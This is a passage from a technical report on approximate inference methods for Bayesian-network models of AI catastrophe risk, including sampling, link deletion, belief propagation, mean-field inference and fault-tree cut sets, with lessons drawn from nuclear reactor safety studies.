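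Particle filtering takes many draws through the network together. After each step, it discards the draws in which the step failed and replaces them with copies of the remaining draws. The estimate of the final probability is the product of the fractions of draws kept at each step. With 2,000 draws, the relative standard error is about 10%, and the computer simulates only 40,000 individual steps.

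Copying also handles shared causes, within limits. Suppose each draw begins by picking at random either the pessimist or the optimist who disagreed about six steps. About 80% of the surviving draws use the pessimist's numbers after the first step, and about 94% do after the second, matching the updated weights from earlier.

The weakness of resampling is that copies add no information about anything drawn before the copying. In the textbook's fire alarm example, about 10 out of 1,000 initial draws include a fire. After someone observes smoke, resampling fills nearly half the population with fires, all copied from those ten or so originals. If a catastrophe depended on a shared cause with probability 0.001, such as the war in the previous section, only about two of 2,000 initial draws would include that cause. An analyst could fix this by making the war more common in the initial draws and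 adjusting the weights, as in importance sampling.

### Gibbs sampling and logical gates

Gibbs sampling keeps the evidence fixed throughout, so the computer never has to discard samples that disagree with it. The computer starts with any complete combination of values that agrees with the evidence. It then repeatedly picks one unobserved variable and redraws it, given the current values of all the others. Over a long run, the share of time that a variable is "yes" approaches its conditional probability, as long as the process can reach every possible combination. Chin and Cooper (2013), in *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, trace this way of fixing the observed variables to Pearl's extension of Henrion's method.

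Logical gates can trap the process. Suppose we run it on the example without evidence, starting with every variable at "no". C can become "yes" only from a state where A or B is "yes", F is "yes" and C is still "no", and the gate makes that state impossible. While C is "no", redrawing F always gives "no" if humans have lost control, and redrawing A always gives "no" if the response has failed. C therefore never changes, and the estimate of P(C) is zero however long the computer runs. Starting from a catastrophe would give an estimate of 1.

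We can avoid this trap by leaving C out and calculating it from A, B and F, but it partly returns when the evidence is that a catastrophe happened. A and B can't both be "no" then, so to get from a catastrophe caused by loss of control to one caused by misuse, the process has to pass through a state in which both have happened. In a race, redrawing B turns it to "yes" only 8% of the time, so the process needs 12.5 attempts on average before it can switch. If the pathways were a hundred times rarer, it would need 1,250. If they could never occur together, it would never switch, and the estimate of P(A | C) would be 0 or 1 depending on where the process started.

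Early trials showed the same behaviour. *Bayesian Belief Network Inference Using Simulation* reports that certain networks converged much more slowly than expected, and attributes this to parts of the network becoming fixed. Redrawing several linked variables together, such as A and B, helps when the analyst knows which ones are stuck.

Dagum and Chavez proved that a related Markov-chain method runs in a reasonable time on some networks, but the proof requires every conditional probability to be above zero, which excludes gates. The bound is also loose. Their measure of dependence, which multiplies a ratio for each variable, comes to 10 × 8 × 2.5 = 200 for the example without C, and the guaranteed running time grows with the fourth power of that number, which is 1.6 billion here. Listing the 16 combinations of R, A, B and F would be quicker. The method's advantage is that its running time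 doesn't depend on how rare the evidence is.

### Sampling error and expert uncertainty

All the calculations so far treat the experts' probabilities as known. When experts give ranges or distributions instead, more draws reduce the sampling error in the output but not the uncertainty that comes from the experts' probabilities.

Nested sampling separates the experts' uncertainty about the probabilities from the randomness of the events. In the outer loop, the computer draws a complete set of probabilities for the network's tables. In the inner loop, it holds those probabilities fixed and estimates P(C) from many forward draws. The spread of the estimates across the outer loop reflects how much the experts' uncertainty affects P(C).

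In the previous section's example with two uncertain table entries, the four equally likely values of P(C) range from 0.010 to 0.058, with a mean of 0.0286 and a standard deviation of 0.0179. If each value is estimated from too few inner draws, sampling noise inflates the estimated spread.

| Inner draws for each set of probabilities | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0244 |
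| 1,000 | 0.0186 |
| 10,000 | 0.0179 |

With 100 inner draws, nearly half the variance is noise. The analyst can estimate the noise from the inner draws and subtract it, or use more draws. If exact inference is feasible for a given set of the experts' numbers, it can replace the inner loop and remove the noise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a single loop over the experts' numbers for this purpose.

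An analyst who only wants the overall probability needs just one forward draw for each set of probabilities, because the average over both kinds of uncertainty is the same however many draws each set gets. About 3,400 such pairs estimate the mean of 0.0286 with a 10% relative standard error. The pairs can't be used to estimate the spread, because each one only records whether a catastrophe happened.

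It is best to report the two uncertainties separately, for example as a mean of 0.0286 with a sampling error of 0.0002 and a range of 0.010 to 0.058 across the experts' numbers. If a single interval combined them, the reader could not tell whether to ask for more computing time or better evidence. In Carlsmith's case, plausible inputs changed the answer by far more than a factor of ten, so a sampling error of a tenth of the estimate would hardly matter.

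Comparing policies takes more precision, because the difference between two probabilities may be much smaller than either. If a policy lowers the chance of a failed response in a race from 0.50 to 0.45, P(C) falls by 0.0026. Estimating that difference with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 800,000 separate draws with the policy and 800,000 without it.

Using the same random numbers for both versions reduces the sample needed to about 39,000 pairs of draws. Most of the sampling noise cancels because the two versions then differ only when a draw has a race and either loss of control or misuse, and F's random number falls between 0.45 and 0.50. If the analyst compares the policies under one set of probabilities at a time, the experts' uncertainty about everything else can partly cancel in the same way.

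## Simplifying the network by removing links

Sampling keeps the whole network but introduces random error. An analyst can instead delete links until exact inference becomes fast, which avoids random error but gives the answer for a slightly different model. A few deletions can be enough. In the 30-by-30 grid from earlier, variable elimination needs a table of at least 2.1 billion entries. Deleting 60 of the grid's 1,740 links cuts it into three strips, each ten variables wide, and no table then needs more than 2,048 entries. But the model now omits any influence between the strips. The analyst has to find links whose removal saves a lot of computation and changes the answer little.

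### Divergence and mutual information

The usual measure of what a simplification loses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the original distribution and Q the simplified one, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every combination x of the variables' values. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number.

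Suppose the analyst deletes the link from the race (R) to the failed response (F) in the example network, but keeps F's overall probability at 0.29. The divergence between the old and new networks is then the mutual information of R and F,

I(R; F) = Σ P(r, f) ln(P(r, f) / (P(r) P(f))),

which measures how much learning one variable tells us about the other on average. If F had other parents, the divergence would be the mutual information given those parents.

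| Link deleted | Mutual information (nats) | P(C) afterwards | Change in P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0286 | – |
| R to F (response fails) | 0.044 | 0.0190 | −34% |
| R to A (loss of control) | 0.022 | 0.0236 | −17% |
| R to B (misuse) | 0.015 | 0.0249 | −13% |

Mutual information ranks the three links correctly here, since deleting a link with higher mutual information lowers the computed probability of catastrophe more. None of these deletions would save much computation, because A, B and F are still parents of C and the treewidth stays at 3.

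The divergence also limits the absolute error. For any event, the probabilities under P and Q differ by at most √(D/2). Deleting the link from R to F therefore changes any probability by at most √(0.044/2) ≈ 0.15. The actual change in P(C) is 0.0096, so this bound is far too loose to be useful.

### Weak links in real networks

*Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences*, a 1994 paper by Kjærulff (2013), applied this measure to the groups of variables in a junction tree. The method looks for two variables that appear together in only one group and are nearly independent given the rest of that group, then splits the group into two smaller ones, each missing one of the two variables. A split can also make other links unnecessary, because software adds many links only to complete the junction tree.

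Kjærulff removed the weakest links first and stopped before the total divergence passed 0.001 nats, which limits the absolute error to about 0.02.

| Network | Links removed | Reduction in table entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder (lymph node disease) | 26 | 36% |
| MUNIN1 (nerve disorders) | 145 | 34% |
| MUNIN2 (nerve disorders) | 190 | 96% |
| Water (a treatment plant) | 126 | 97% |

MUNIN2 went from 183.5 million table entries to 7.3 million, which made exact inference possible on the computers of the time. The savings on MUNIN2 and Water were so large partly because Kjærulff had fixed some variables without parents at their normal state. The results are better evidence of savings in computation than of accuracy, because the paper gives a theoretical limit on the error but no measured errors for particular queries.

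Finding the weak links requires the table for each group, but a network that requires approximation may have groups too large to tabulate. For MUNIN2, Kjærulff estimated the tables from 10,000 forward samples. Santana and Provan, in *An Analysis of Bayesian Network Model-Approximation Techniques*, found that deleting links was both more accurate and faster than learning a simpler network from cases sampled from the original network.

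Splitting a group distorts forward queries less than deleting an arrow does. In the example, R and F appear together only in the group {R, A, B, F}. Splitting it leaves the joint distribution of A, B and F intact, so P(C) stays at exactly 0.0286. The error appears when the analyst enters evidence. P(R | C) falls from 0.90 to 0.79, because the failed response no longer counts as evidence of a race. Kjærulff warns that the limit on the error is only a rough guide once there is evidence.

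### Why rare joint events barely count

Suppose a joined model replaces the race with a direct link from A to B and keeps their joint distribution the same. That link carries only 0.0006 nats, a seventieth of what the link from R to F carries, which is within Kjærulff's limit of 0.001. But deleting it more than halves the probability that both loss of control and misuse happen.

| A | B | With the link | Without it | Contribution to the divergence |
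|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.00247 | 0.00115 | +0.0019 |
| yes | no | 0.03453 | 0.03585 | −0.0013 |
| no | yes | 0.02853 | 0.02985 | −0.0013 |
| no | no | 0.93447 | 0.93315 | +0.0013 |

The divergence is an average over all combinations, weighted by their probability. The first row has by far the largest proportional error, but its weight is only 0.00247. Halving the probability p of a rare event can add as little as 0.19p nats to the divergence. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, that is 0.0000002 nats. An approximation with a total divergence of 0.001 nats could halve any probability up to about 0.5%.

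A link can also carry a lot of information without affecting the query. Suppose the experts add a variable for alarmed news coverage, which has a probability of 0.9 in a race and 0.1 otherwise. The link from the race to the coverage carries 0.32 nats, about 500 times as much as the link from A to B. Deleting it leaves P(C) unchanged, because news coverage doesn't influence anything else in the model. An analyst who ranked links by mutual information alone would keep this link and delete the one between the two pathways.

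### Criteria aimed at the query

*Approximating Bayesian belief networks by arc removal* (van Engelen, 1997) instead limits the error in the probabilities themselves. The analyst sets the largest acceptable absolute error, before and after evidence is observed, and the method removes a set of links that keeps the error within that limit. This is closer to what a decision-maker cares about than a divergence is, but, as with sampling, an acceptable absolute error can be larger than a rare event's probability.

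The best links to delete also depend on the evidence in the query, because a link that hardly matters on average may matter a great deal once a catastrophe has happened. *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion* (2012), a paper from 2005, takes the evidence into account when it adjusts the network for the deleted links, and it bounds the divergence that remains given that evidence. It still ignores the evidence when choosing which links to delete, an approach it calls "a bit primitive".

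For a catastrophe model, the most direct criterion is the proportional change in P(C) when the analyst deletes a link, as in the first table above. Computing that exactly requires solving the original network, which may be infeasible. But the analyst can rank the links using estimates, obtained by sampling both versions of the network with the same random numbers, as when comparing policies. For the link from R to F, about 13,000 pairs of draws estimate the change in P(C) with a relative standard error of 10%. The analyst could do this once, delete the links that have little effect, and then use exact inference for the many later queries that sensitivity analysis requires. Testing links one at a time can miss links that matter only together, as with the weak correlations among insurance losses.

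### Keeping only a tree

A tree is the most drastic simplification that still leaves every variable connected, and it has a treewidth of 1. C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed in 1968 how to find the tree that diverges least from the original distribution. The analyst calculates the mutual information of every pair of variables, then adds links from the strongest to the weakest, skipping any that would close a loop. This gives the tree with the largest total mutual information, and therefore the smallest divergence. The tree reproduces the original joint probabilities of every pair of variables that it links.

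In the example, the four strongest links that form no loop are R–F (0.044 nats), A–C (0.039), F–C (0.036) and B–C (0.030). The tree keeps these four and drops the links from the race to the two pathways.

| Query | Original network | Chow-Liu tree |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 0.0286 | 0.0286 |
| P(C given a race) | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| P(C given no race) | 0.0040 | 0.0197 |
| P(R given C) | 0.90 | 0.52 |
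| P(A and B) | 0.0025 | 0.0081 |

The tree gives exactly the right probability of catastrophe, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to slow the race. In the original network, a catastrophe is more than twenty times as likely with a race as without one, while in the tree it is only two and a half times as likely. The tree also overstates the probability of both pathways occurring together by a factor of more than three, because it can't represent explaining away. A lower divergence from the original doesn't guarantee a better answer to the query that matters. Deleting only the link from R to F gives a divergence of 0.044 nats, compared with 0.061 for the tree, but gets P(C) wrong by a third.

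The correct P(C) is not much of a benefit either, because building the tree requires the joint probability of every pair of variables, and the pairs that include C already give P(C). The method makes more sense for its original purpose of approximating a distribution from data, where one can estimate these joint probabilities by counting how often each pair of values occurs.

The analyst can also choose a network between a tree and the full network by allowing a moderate treewidth. Chow and Liu's method finds the best tree quickly, but *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* notes that finding the best network is NP-hard for any treewidth limit above 1. It also cites evidence that limiting treewidth does little harm on real data sets and may improve predictions on new data. That evidence concerns average fit, which again gives rare combinations little weight.

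### Fusing networks under a treewidth limit

A treewidth limit is most useful when several experts have drawn different graphs, because unrestricted fusion keeps every dependence that any expert included. Torrijos, Gámez and Puerta (2024), in *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth using Genetic Algorithms*, show three simple graphs over the same five variables fusing into a network with nine of the ten possible links. Their method looks for the network closest to the unrestricted fusion without exceeding a chosen treewidth, and measures closeness by counting the links that differ between the two moralised graphs.

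A simple way to search is to start with no links, go through the candidate links from the most common among the experts to the least common, and add each one unless it would break the limit. This is a greedy algorithm because it never reverses a choice. Torrijos and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate networks, combines pairs of them, makes random changes, and favours the networks that score best. On randomly generated networks of 25 and 50 variables, the genetic algorithm did clearly better, and in the best cases it produced a fifth as many differences as the greedy algorithm.

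A single bad input can distort the result of this first version. In *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning*, Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues (2025) give an example with 99 identical simple networks and one dense network with spurious links. The full fusion is essentially a copy of the dense network. It differs from the 100 inputs by an average of 5.94 links, and limiting its treewidth only reduces this to 3. They therefore changed the goal to finding the network with the smallest average distance from the inputs, which is 0.06 links in this example.

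They tested the new method on seven published networks with 20 to 56 variables. For each network, they made sets of 10, 30 or 50 randomly altered copies, fused each set, and filled in the probability tables from 5,000 simulated cases. The error below is the average absolute difference between the marginal probabilities in the resulting network and those in the original.

| Network | Average error | Failures in 551 configurations |
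|---|---|---|
| Altered copies, before fusion | 0.038 | 0 |
| Limited treewidth, genetic algorithm | 0.041 | 4 to 7 |
| Limited treewidth, greedy algorithm | 0.047 to 0.050 | 116 to 123 |
| Unrestricted fusion | 0.055 | 280 |

The networks with limited treewidth lost little compared with the copies they came from, and had lower error than the full fusion even where the full fusion worked. Filling in the tables for the full fusion also took about a hundred times as long. Its error was probably higher because it had too many table entries to estimate from 5,000 cases. Experts who supply probabilities directly wouldn't have that problem, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of limiting treewidth in a risk model.

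An average error of 0.041 is also larger than P(C) in the example. The average covers all the variables in a network, most of which represent events far more common than a catastrophe, so it doesn't measure how accurately the method would estimate a rare event. Marginal errors also don't measure whether the simplified network preserves the probability that two failures occur together.

Choosing the network closest to the average expert is roughly a majority vote on each link. This does little harm when only one expert in a hundred includes a link, since that expert would also get only 1% of the weight in an equal linear pool, but it matters more when a large minority includes it. Suppose 40 of 100 experts think a race weakens the response, and the other 60 agree with them about everything else, including the overall 0.29 probability that the response fails. The linear pool gives a P(C) of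 0.0228. A majority vote would delete the link and give 0.0190, which is 17% lower.

The analyst also has to choose the treewidth limit in advance, with little guidance. *Bayesian Network Structural Consensus via Greedy Min-Cut Analysis* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need this limit. The method removes links step by step and selects the network that best preserves the structure of the inputs. The paper also criticises trimming a full fusion, arguing that trimming a flawed fusion makes it smaller but doesn't make it meaningful.

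### Loopy belief propagation

All these methods discard the information in a deleted link. Loopy belief propagation, which EPIS-BN uses to prepare its sampling, can be understood as deleting links and then restoring some of that information.

In belief propagation, each variable sends messages to its neighbours. A message from parent to child gives the parent's probabilities based on all the evidence except that on the child's side. A message from child to parent gives weights for how well each of the parent's values explains the evidence on the child's side. Each variable uses its incoming messages to update its own probabilities, then sends new messages, leaving out of each one whatever came from the recipient. The results are only approximate on a network with loops, because a message can return to its sender by another route and be counted as new evidence.

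Choi and Darwiche (2006), in *An Edge Deletion Semantics for Belief Propagation and Its Practical Impact*, proved that belief propagation amounts to exact inference on a simpler network, made by deleting links until no loops remain. When a link from X to Y is deleted, Y gets a copy of X as its parent. The copy has its own probabilities, which stand in for what the rest of the network implies about X, and X gets weights that stand in for the evidence on Y's side. These probabilities and weights must give X and its copy the same probability of being in each state, and the rounds of message passing search for values that do so.

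In the example, deleting the links from R to B and from R to F removes all the loops. With no evidence, the compensation gives each copy of R a probability of 0.3, the same as R itself, so B and F keep the right marginals. But the copies vary independently of R, so B and F lose their connection to A. Loopy belief propagation therefore gives a P(C) of 0.0194, the same value the analyst would get by assuming that A, B and F are independent.

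Results are better when the evidence is a catastrophe. The messages settle within a few rounds and give P(R | C) = 0.81, P(A | C) = 0.56 and P(B | C) = 0.48, compared with exact values of 0.90, 0.57 and 0.47. They also give an estimate of the probability of the evidence, known as the Bethe approximation. Here that estimate is P(C) = 0.0326, which is 14% too high, while the algorithm's other estimate, 0.0194, is 32% too low. The disagreement between the two estimates is a warning sign that an analyst can check for without knowing the exact answer.

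Choi and Darwiche's account suggests improving the approximation by restoring some of the deleted links while keeping the network easy to solve. Restoring all of them would give the exact answer. In the example, restoring the link from R to F raises P(C) from 0.0194 to 0.0249. Restoring the link from R to B instead lowers it to 0.0190, slightly further from the exact answer. Choi and Darwiche chose links by mutual information and found that restoring some improved the results with little extra computation, while restoring links with low mutual information could add computation without improving the answer.

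Choi and Darwiche developed this method in two later papers. In *Focusing Generalizations of Belief Propagation on Targeted Queries*, they choose which links to restore based on each link's effect on particular variables, which suits an analyst who mainly wants P(C). In *Approximating the partition function by deleting and then correcting for model edges* (2008), they estimate the probability of the evidence by solving the simplified network and then correcting for each deleted link. The Bethe approximation is the extreme case of this second method, and keeping more links improves on it but takes more computation.

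### When the messages fail to settle

If a network has loops, the messages may never settle. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013), a study from 1999, tested the algorithm on four kinds of network and compared the results with exact answers. The messages settled in all three smaller ones: a layered network like those used in image analysis, a small artificial network of diseases and symptoms, and ALARM, which doctors designed to monitor patients in intensive care. This took about 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the answers correlated closely with the exact ones. On ALARM, likelihood weighting with 200 samples did noticeably worse.

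The fourth network was QMR-DT, the large database of diseases and symptoms described earlier. Exact answers were available for four cases, and the algorithm didn't converge in any of them. Most probabilities jumped back and forth between two quite different values, and the correct value sometimes lay outside that range.

Murphy and colleagues traced the problem largely to low probabilities. In QMR-DT, a typical disease has a prior probability of around 0.001. When they replaced these priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, the algorithm settled in all four cases and gave accurate answers. When they gave the small artificial network very low priors, the algorithm began to oscillate there too. They suspected that the real cause was evidence with a very low probability under the model, but such evidence caused almost no trouble on the layered network, where 98 of 100 runs settled under the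 usual test and all 100 settled under a slightly looser one.

Simple fixes for the oscillation didn't work. Averaging the two values gave very poor results. Mixing each new message with the previous one made oscillation less common, but in several cases the algorithm then settled on quite wrong answers. This is worse for an analyst than oscillation, because oscillation is visible.

A catastrophe model may be closer to QMR-DT than to ALARM, because it has many low probabilities and its most interesting conditional queries take a catastrophe as evidence. Low probabilities alone don't always cause oscillation. In the example network, the messages still settle if both pathways are a thousand times less likely. But that network has only five variables, while each QMR-DT symptom can have many possible causes, as can the final variable in a joined risk model. The safest use of the algorithm is probably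 to guide importance sampling, as in EPIS-BN.

### Mean-field inference

In variational inference, the analyst chooses a family of simple distributions and searches it for the one closest to the true distribution given the evidence. *A Variational Approach for Approximating Bayesian Networks by Edge Deletion* applies this idea to deleted links. It chooses the compensating numbers to minimise the divergence between the approximate and true distributions, instead of making each variable match its copy. Mean-field inference removes every link, so the approximation Q is a product of separate distributions, one for each variable.

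Measured by D(P‖Q), the best such product would use each variable's true probability given the evidence. Finding those probabilities is the original problem, so mean-field inference minimises the divergence in the other direction, D(Q‖P), which doesn't require them. For evidence e,

ln P(e) ≥ Σₓ Q(x) ln P(x, e) − Σₓ Q(x) ln Q(x),

and the gap between the two sides is exactly the divergence of Q from the true conditional distribution. The algorithm adjusts one variable's distribution at a time, each time making the right-hand side as large as possible. The right-hand side never falls, so the algorithm can't oscillate as loopy belief propagation does. It also gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of the evidence, which is unusual among fast approximations.

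Logical gates cause serious problems for mean-field inference, however, because D(Q‖P) is infinite if Q gives any probability to a combination that P rules out. Given a catastrophe in the example, A and B can't both be "no". Since Q treats A and B as independent, it can rule this out only by making one of them certain to be "yes". Mean-field inference therefore attributes the catastrophe entirely to one pathway.

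| Query | Exact | Loopy belief propagation | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 0.0286 | 0.0326 | at least 0.0163 |
| P(R given C) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| P(A given C) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1 |
| P(B given C) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

These mean-field numbers are for the better of two solutions. If the search begins with misuse as the certain cause, it stays there, and the lower bound on P(C) is at most 0.0134. An analyst using either solution to allocate a safety budget would neglect one of two almost equally important pathways.

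The remedy is to allow Q a few links. Wiegerinck and Kappen use a second, simpler Bayesian network as Q and optimise it step by step. In the example, a single link between A and B allows Q to exclude the impossible combination without being restricted to one pathway. The lower bound on P(C) then rises to at least 0.0284, within 1% of the exact answer. The mutual information between A and B was only 0.0006 nats before the catastrophe was observed, so a rule based on mutual information without evidence would have deleted this link first.

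## Keeping only the likeliest combinations of failures

An analyst can also simplify the calculation by ignoring the least likely ways for a catastrophe to happen and adding up the probabilities of the rest. The nuclear industry estimates the risk of reactor accidents almost exclusively this way. Adding the probabilities introduces little error when every failure is rare. The larger danger is that the analyst discards a combination of failures that looks negligible only because they treated the failures as independent.

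### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through "and" and "or" gates to basic events, such as a valve failing to open. It is a Bayesian network in which every variable with parents is a logical gate, and the basic events are normally independent. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a combination that is not enough. Small cut sets point to a system's weak spots, as *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) notes.

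In the example network, catastrophe (C) requires loss of control (A) or misuse (B), together with a failed response (F). "(A or B) and F" is the same as "(A and F) or (B and F)", so the minimal cut sets are {A, F} and {B, F}.

Larger trees can have far too many cut sets to list. If an accident requires ten safeguards to fail and each can fail in five ways, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cut sets. Software therefore builds each combination one event at a time and abandons it once its probability falls below a cutoff, since adding another event can only lower the probability. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020) describes a commercial program, RiskSpectrum PSA, that uses a cutoff to handle plant models with tens of thousands of basic events. Even with the cutoff, these models produce hundreds of thousands of cut sets.

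### Adding up the cut sets

Let qⱼ be the probability of cut set j, which is the product of its events' probabilities if they are independent. The rare-event approximation is the sum

P ≈ Σⱼ qⱼ

and the minimal-cut upper bound is

P ≈ 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − qⱼ).

The sum is too high because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together. The upper-bound formula is also too high, though never higher than the sum. It treats the cut sets as independent, but cut sets that share an event tend to occur together, which makes it less likely that at least one occurs. The formula is only guaranteed to give an upper bound if the basic events are independent, the tree contains no "not", and the list of cut sets is complete. Epstein and Rauzy add in *Can We Trust PSA?* (2010, first published in 2005) that every basic event should have a probability below about 0.01 for the formula to be accurate.

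| Calculation for the example network | P(C) |
|---|---|
| Sum, with A, B and F independent | 0.0197 |
| Upper bound, with A, B and F independent | 0.0196 |
| Exact, with A, B and F independent | 0.0194 |
| Sum, with the race as a shared cause | 0.0298 |
| Exact, with the race as a shared cause | 0.0286 |

Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets makes the answer 2% too high under independence and 4% too high with the race included. Both errors are far smaller than the 32% error from assuming independence.

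The sum becomes unreliable when likely events appear in many cut sets. Suppose ten pathways each have a probability of 0.10 in a race, and all of them also require a failed response, which has a probability of 0.5. The sum is 0.50, the upper bound is 0.40 and the exact answer is 0.33. With 30 pathways, the sum would be 1.5. In Epstein and Rauzy's example, a system fails if any three of its six components fail, and each component has a 0.1 probability of failing. The sum is 0.020, about a quarter above the exact 0.0159.

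### Safeguards that fail together

Reactors have several copies of important safeguards, and one design fault or fire can disable them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The beta-factor model represents it with one extra number, β, which is the fraction of each safeguard's failures that disable every copy at once. If each of three safeguards fails with probability Q, the probability that all three fail is about

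βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that all three safeguards fail is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. If the failures were independent, it would be one in a million. Adding a fourth safeguard would lower the independent figure to one in 100 million but leave the beta-factor figure at about one in a thousand.

It therefore matters whether the analyst applies the cutoff before or after adding shared causes. Suppose the analyst sets a cutoff of one in 100,000 and plans to add shared causes to the list of cut sets afterwards. The combination of all three failures has a true probability of one in 1,000, which is 100 times the cutoff. But it appears to have a probability of one in a million, so the software drops it and nobody checks whether the failures share a cause.

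The same thing can happen in the example. If the analyst treats A, B and F as independent, {A, F} has a probability of 0.0107 and {B, F} has 0.0090. A cutoff of 0.01 then removes the misuse pathway and leaves an estimate of 0.0107, less than 40% of the true value. If the analyst first splits each cut set according to whether there is a race, the two combinations with a race have probabilities of 0.0150 and 0.0120, and the two without one have 0.0014 each. The same cutoff now keeps both pathways and gives an estimate of 0.0270, only 6% too low.

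### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate the probability of a core melt. For common-cause failures, it calculated one figure meant to be too low and another meant to be too high, then took their geometric mean.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, examined how the study applied this to three neighbouring control rods, which are used to shut down the reactor. Each rod had a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. If the rods failed independently, the probability of all three failing would be 10⁻¹². Under a beta-factor model with β = 0.01, 1% of failures would affect all three rods, and the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The study therefore used 10⁻⁹.

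The review said the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic mean would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. As in the dispute over Bates's essay, the arithmetic mean is right for somebody who thinks the two models are equally likely to be correct. When the data were this poor, Lewis and colleagues preferred to report only bounds, provided they were narrow enough to be useful.

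Some evidence also suggested that the study had underestimated how often the whole shutdown system would fail. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the system inoperable. The review used that one failure in 659 reactor-years to estimate a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ that the system would fail when needed. This is four to five times the study's estimate, though it is imprecise because it rests on a single failure.

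In analysing the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the study mistook a shared cause for chance. The fire disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. The last four of the reactor's eleven relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they all used compressed air from the same tank, which ran out. The study treated that time as random and calculated a 63% probability that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just travelled 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

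The reviewers considered fault trees a sound method and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because cautious assumptions elsewhere might offset the neglected common causes. But they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, was less critical. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of less than four, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic.

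### Checking the approximation with exact answers

For decades, nobody could measure the error that the sums and cutoffs introduced in large plant models, because nobody could compute the exact answers. Binary decision diagrams, a form of compilation like the arithmetic circuits described earlier, made exact answers possible for some models. A diagram splits on one event at a time, with one branch if the event occurs and another if it doesn't, and merges branches whose remaining steps are identical.

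In the example, the diagram first branches on whether the response fails. If it doesn't, there is no catastrophe. If it does, the diagram branches on loss of control and then, if control is kept, on misuse. The probability of catastrophe, calculated from the last node back to the first, is 0.031 at the misuse node, 0.037 + 0.963 × 0.031 = 0.0669 at the loss-of-control node, and 0.29 × 0.0669 = 0.0194 at the top. This is exact for independent events, so it leaves out the effect of the race. To include that effect, the diagram would have to branch on the race first and use different probabilities on each branch.

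Diagrams can be very compact. One in a thesis by Nusbaumer (2007), *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, has 37,000 nodes and represents a billion cut sets. But in the worst case a diagram's size grows exponentially, which had prevented analysts from using diagrams for the largest plant models.

Epstein and Rauzy found a way to calculate the exact frequency of all 181 accident sequences in a model of a Japanese nuclear plant that had lost its external power supply. Each sequence specifies which safety systems work and which fail, and the largest had about 1,700 basic events. They compared the exact frequencies with those calculated from cut sets with a cutoff. The cut-set frequencies were too low for 53 sequences and too high for 128, and they put the sequences in a different order. Epstein and Rauzy cautioned against drawing definitive conclusions from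 one model, but considered it enough to "ring the alarm bell".

Some of the figures are too low because of the cutoff, and some are too high because of double counting. Figures can also be too high because cut sets record only failures, so when one system fails and another works, the standard method has no accurate way to include the success. In the example, the probability that humans lose control but the response works is 0.0206. Leaving out the successful response would give 0.037, which is 80% too high. This error is negligible only if the response almost always works.

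Epstein presented the results to an NRC advisory committee in October 2007, and the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007) records the members' objections. One asked whether the sequences with the largest errors (100% to 300%) were so rare that they hardly mattered, but Epstein couldn't remember. The chairman said nobody would care about the difference between 3.2 and 3 in 100,000.

Epstein also reported that, in another plant model, the values and order of the sequences changed but the total frequency of core damage barely did. He called this fortuitous, since no mathematical rule makes the errors cancel. They did not cancel in a cooling system at the Seabrook plant, where the sum over the retained cut sets was too low by a factor of ten. Epstein and Rauzy show how this can happen with a simple example, in which keeping a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each but dropping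 a million with 10⁻¹¹ each leaves out about ten times as much risk as it keeps.

Calculating the probability of the retained cut sets exactly doesn't solve this problem. It lowers the estimate by removing double counting that may have been compensating for the discarded sets. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) acknowledges that as software adds more cut sets, their combined figure eventually exceeds the true probability, but an analyst can't tell when.

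A cutoff can distort decisions about safeguards even when the total is accurate. Suppose a safeguard fails with a probability of one in a million, and its failure causes an accident if combined with a one-in-a-thousand event. That cut set has a probability of 10⁻⁹, so a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ removes it. If the total risk is 10⁻⁶, the loss is trivial. But removing the safeguard would raise the true risk about a thousandfold, and a calculation using only the remaining cut sets would show no change. To assess such a change correctly, the software has to generate the cut sets again each time.

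### When the inputs are judgements

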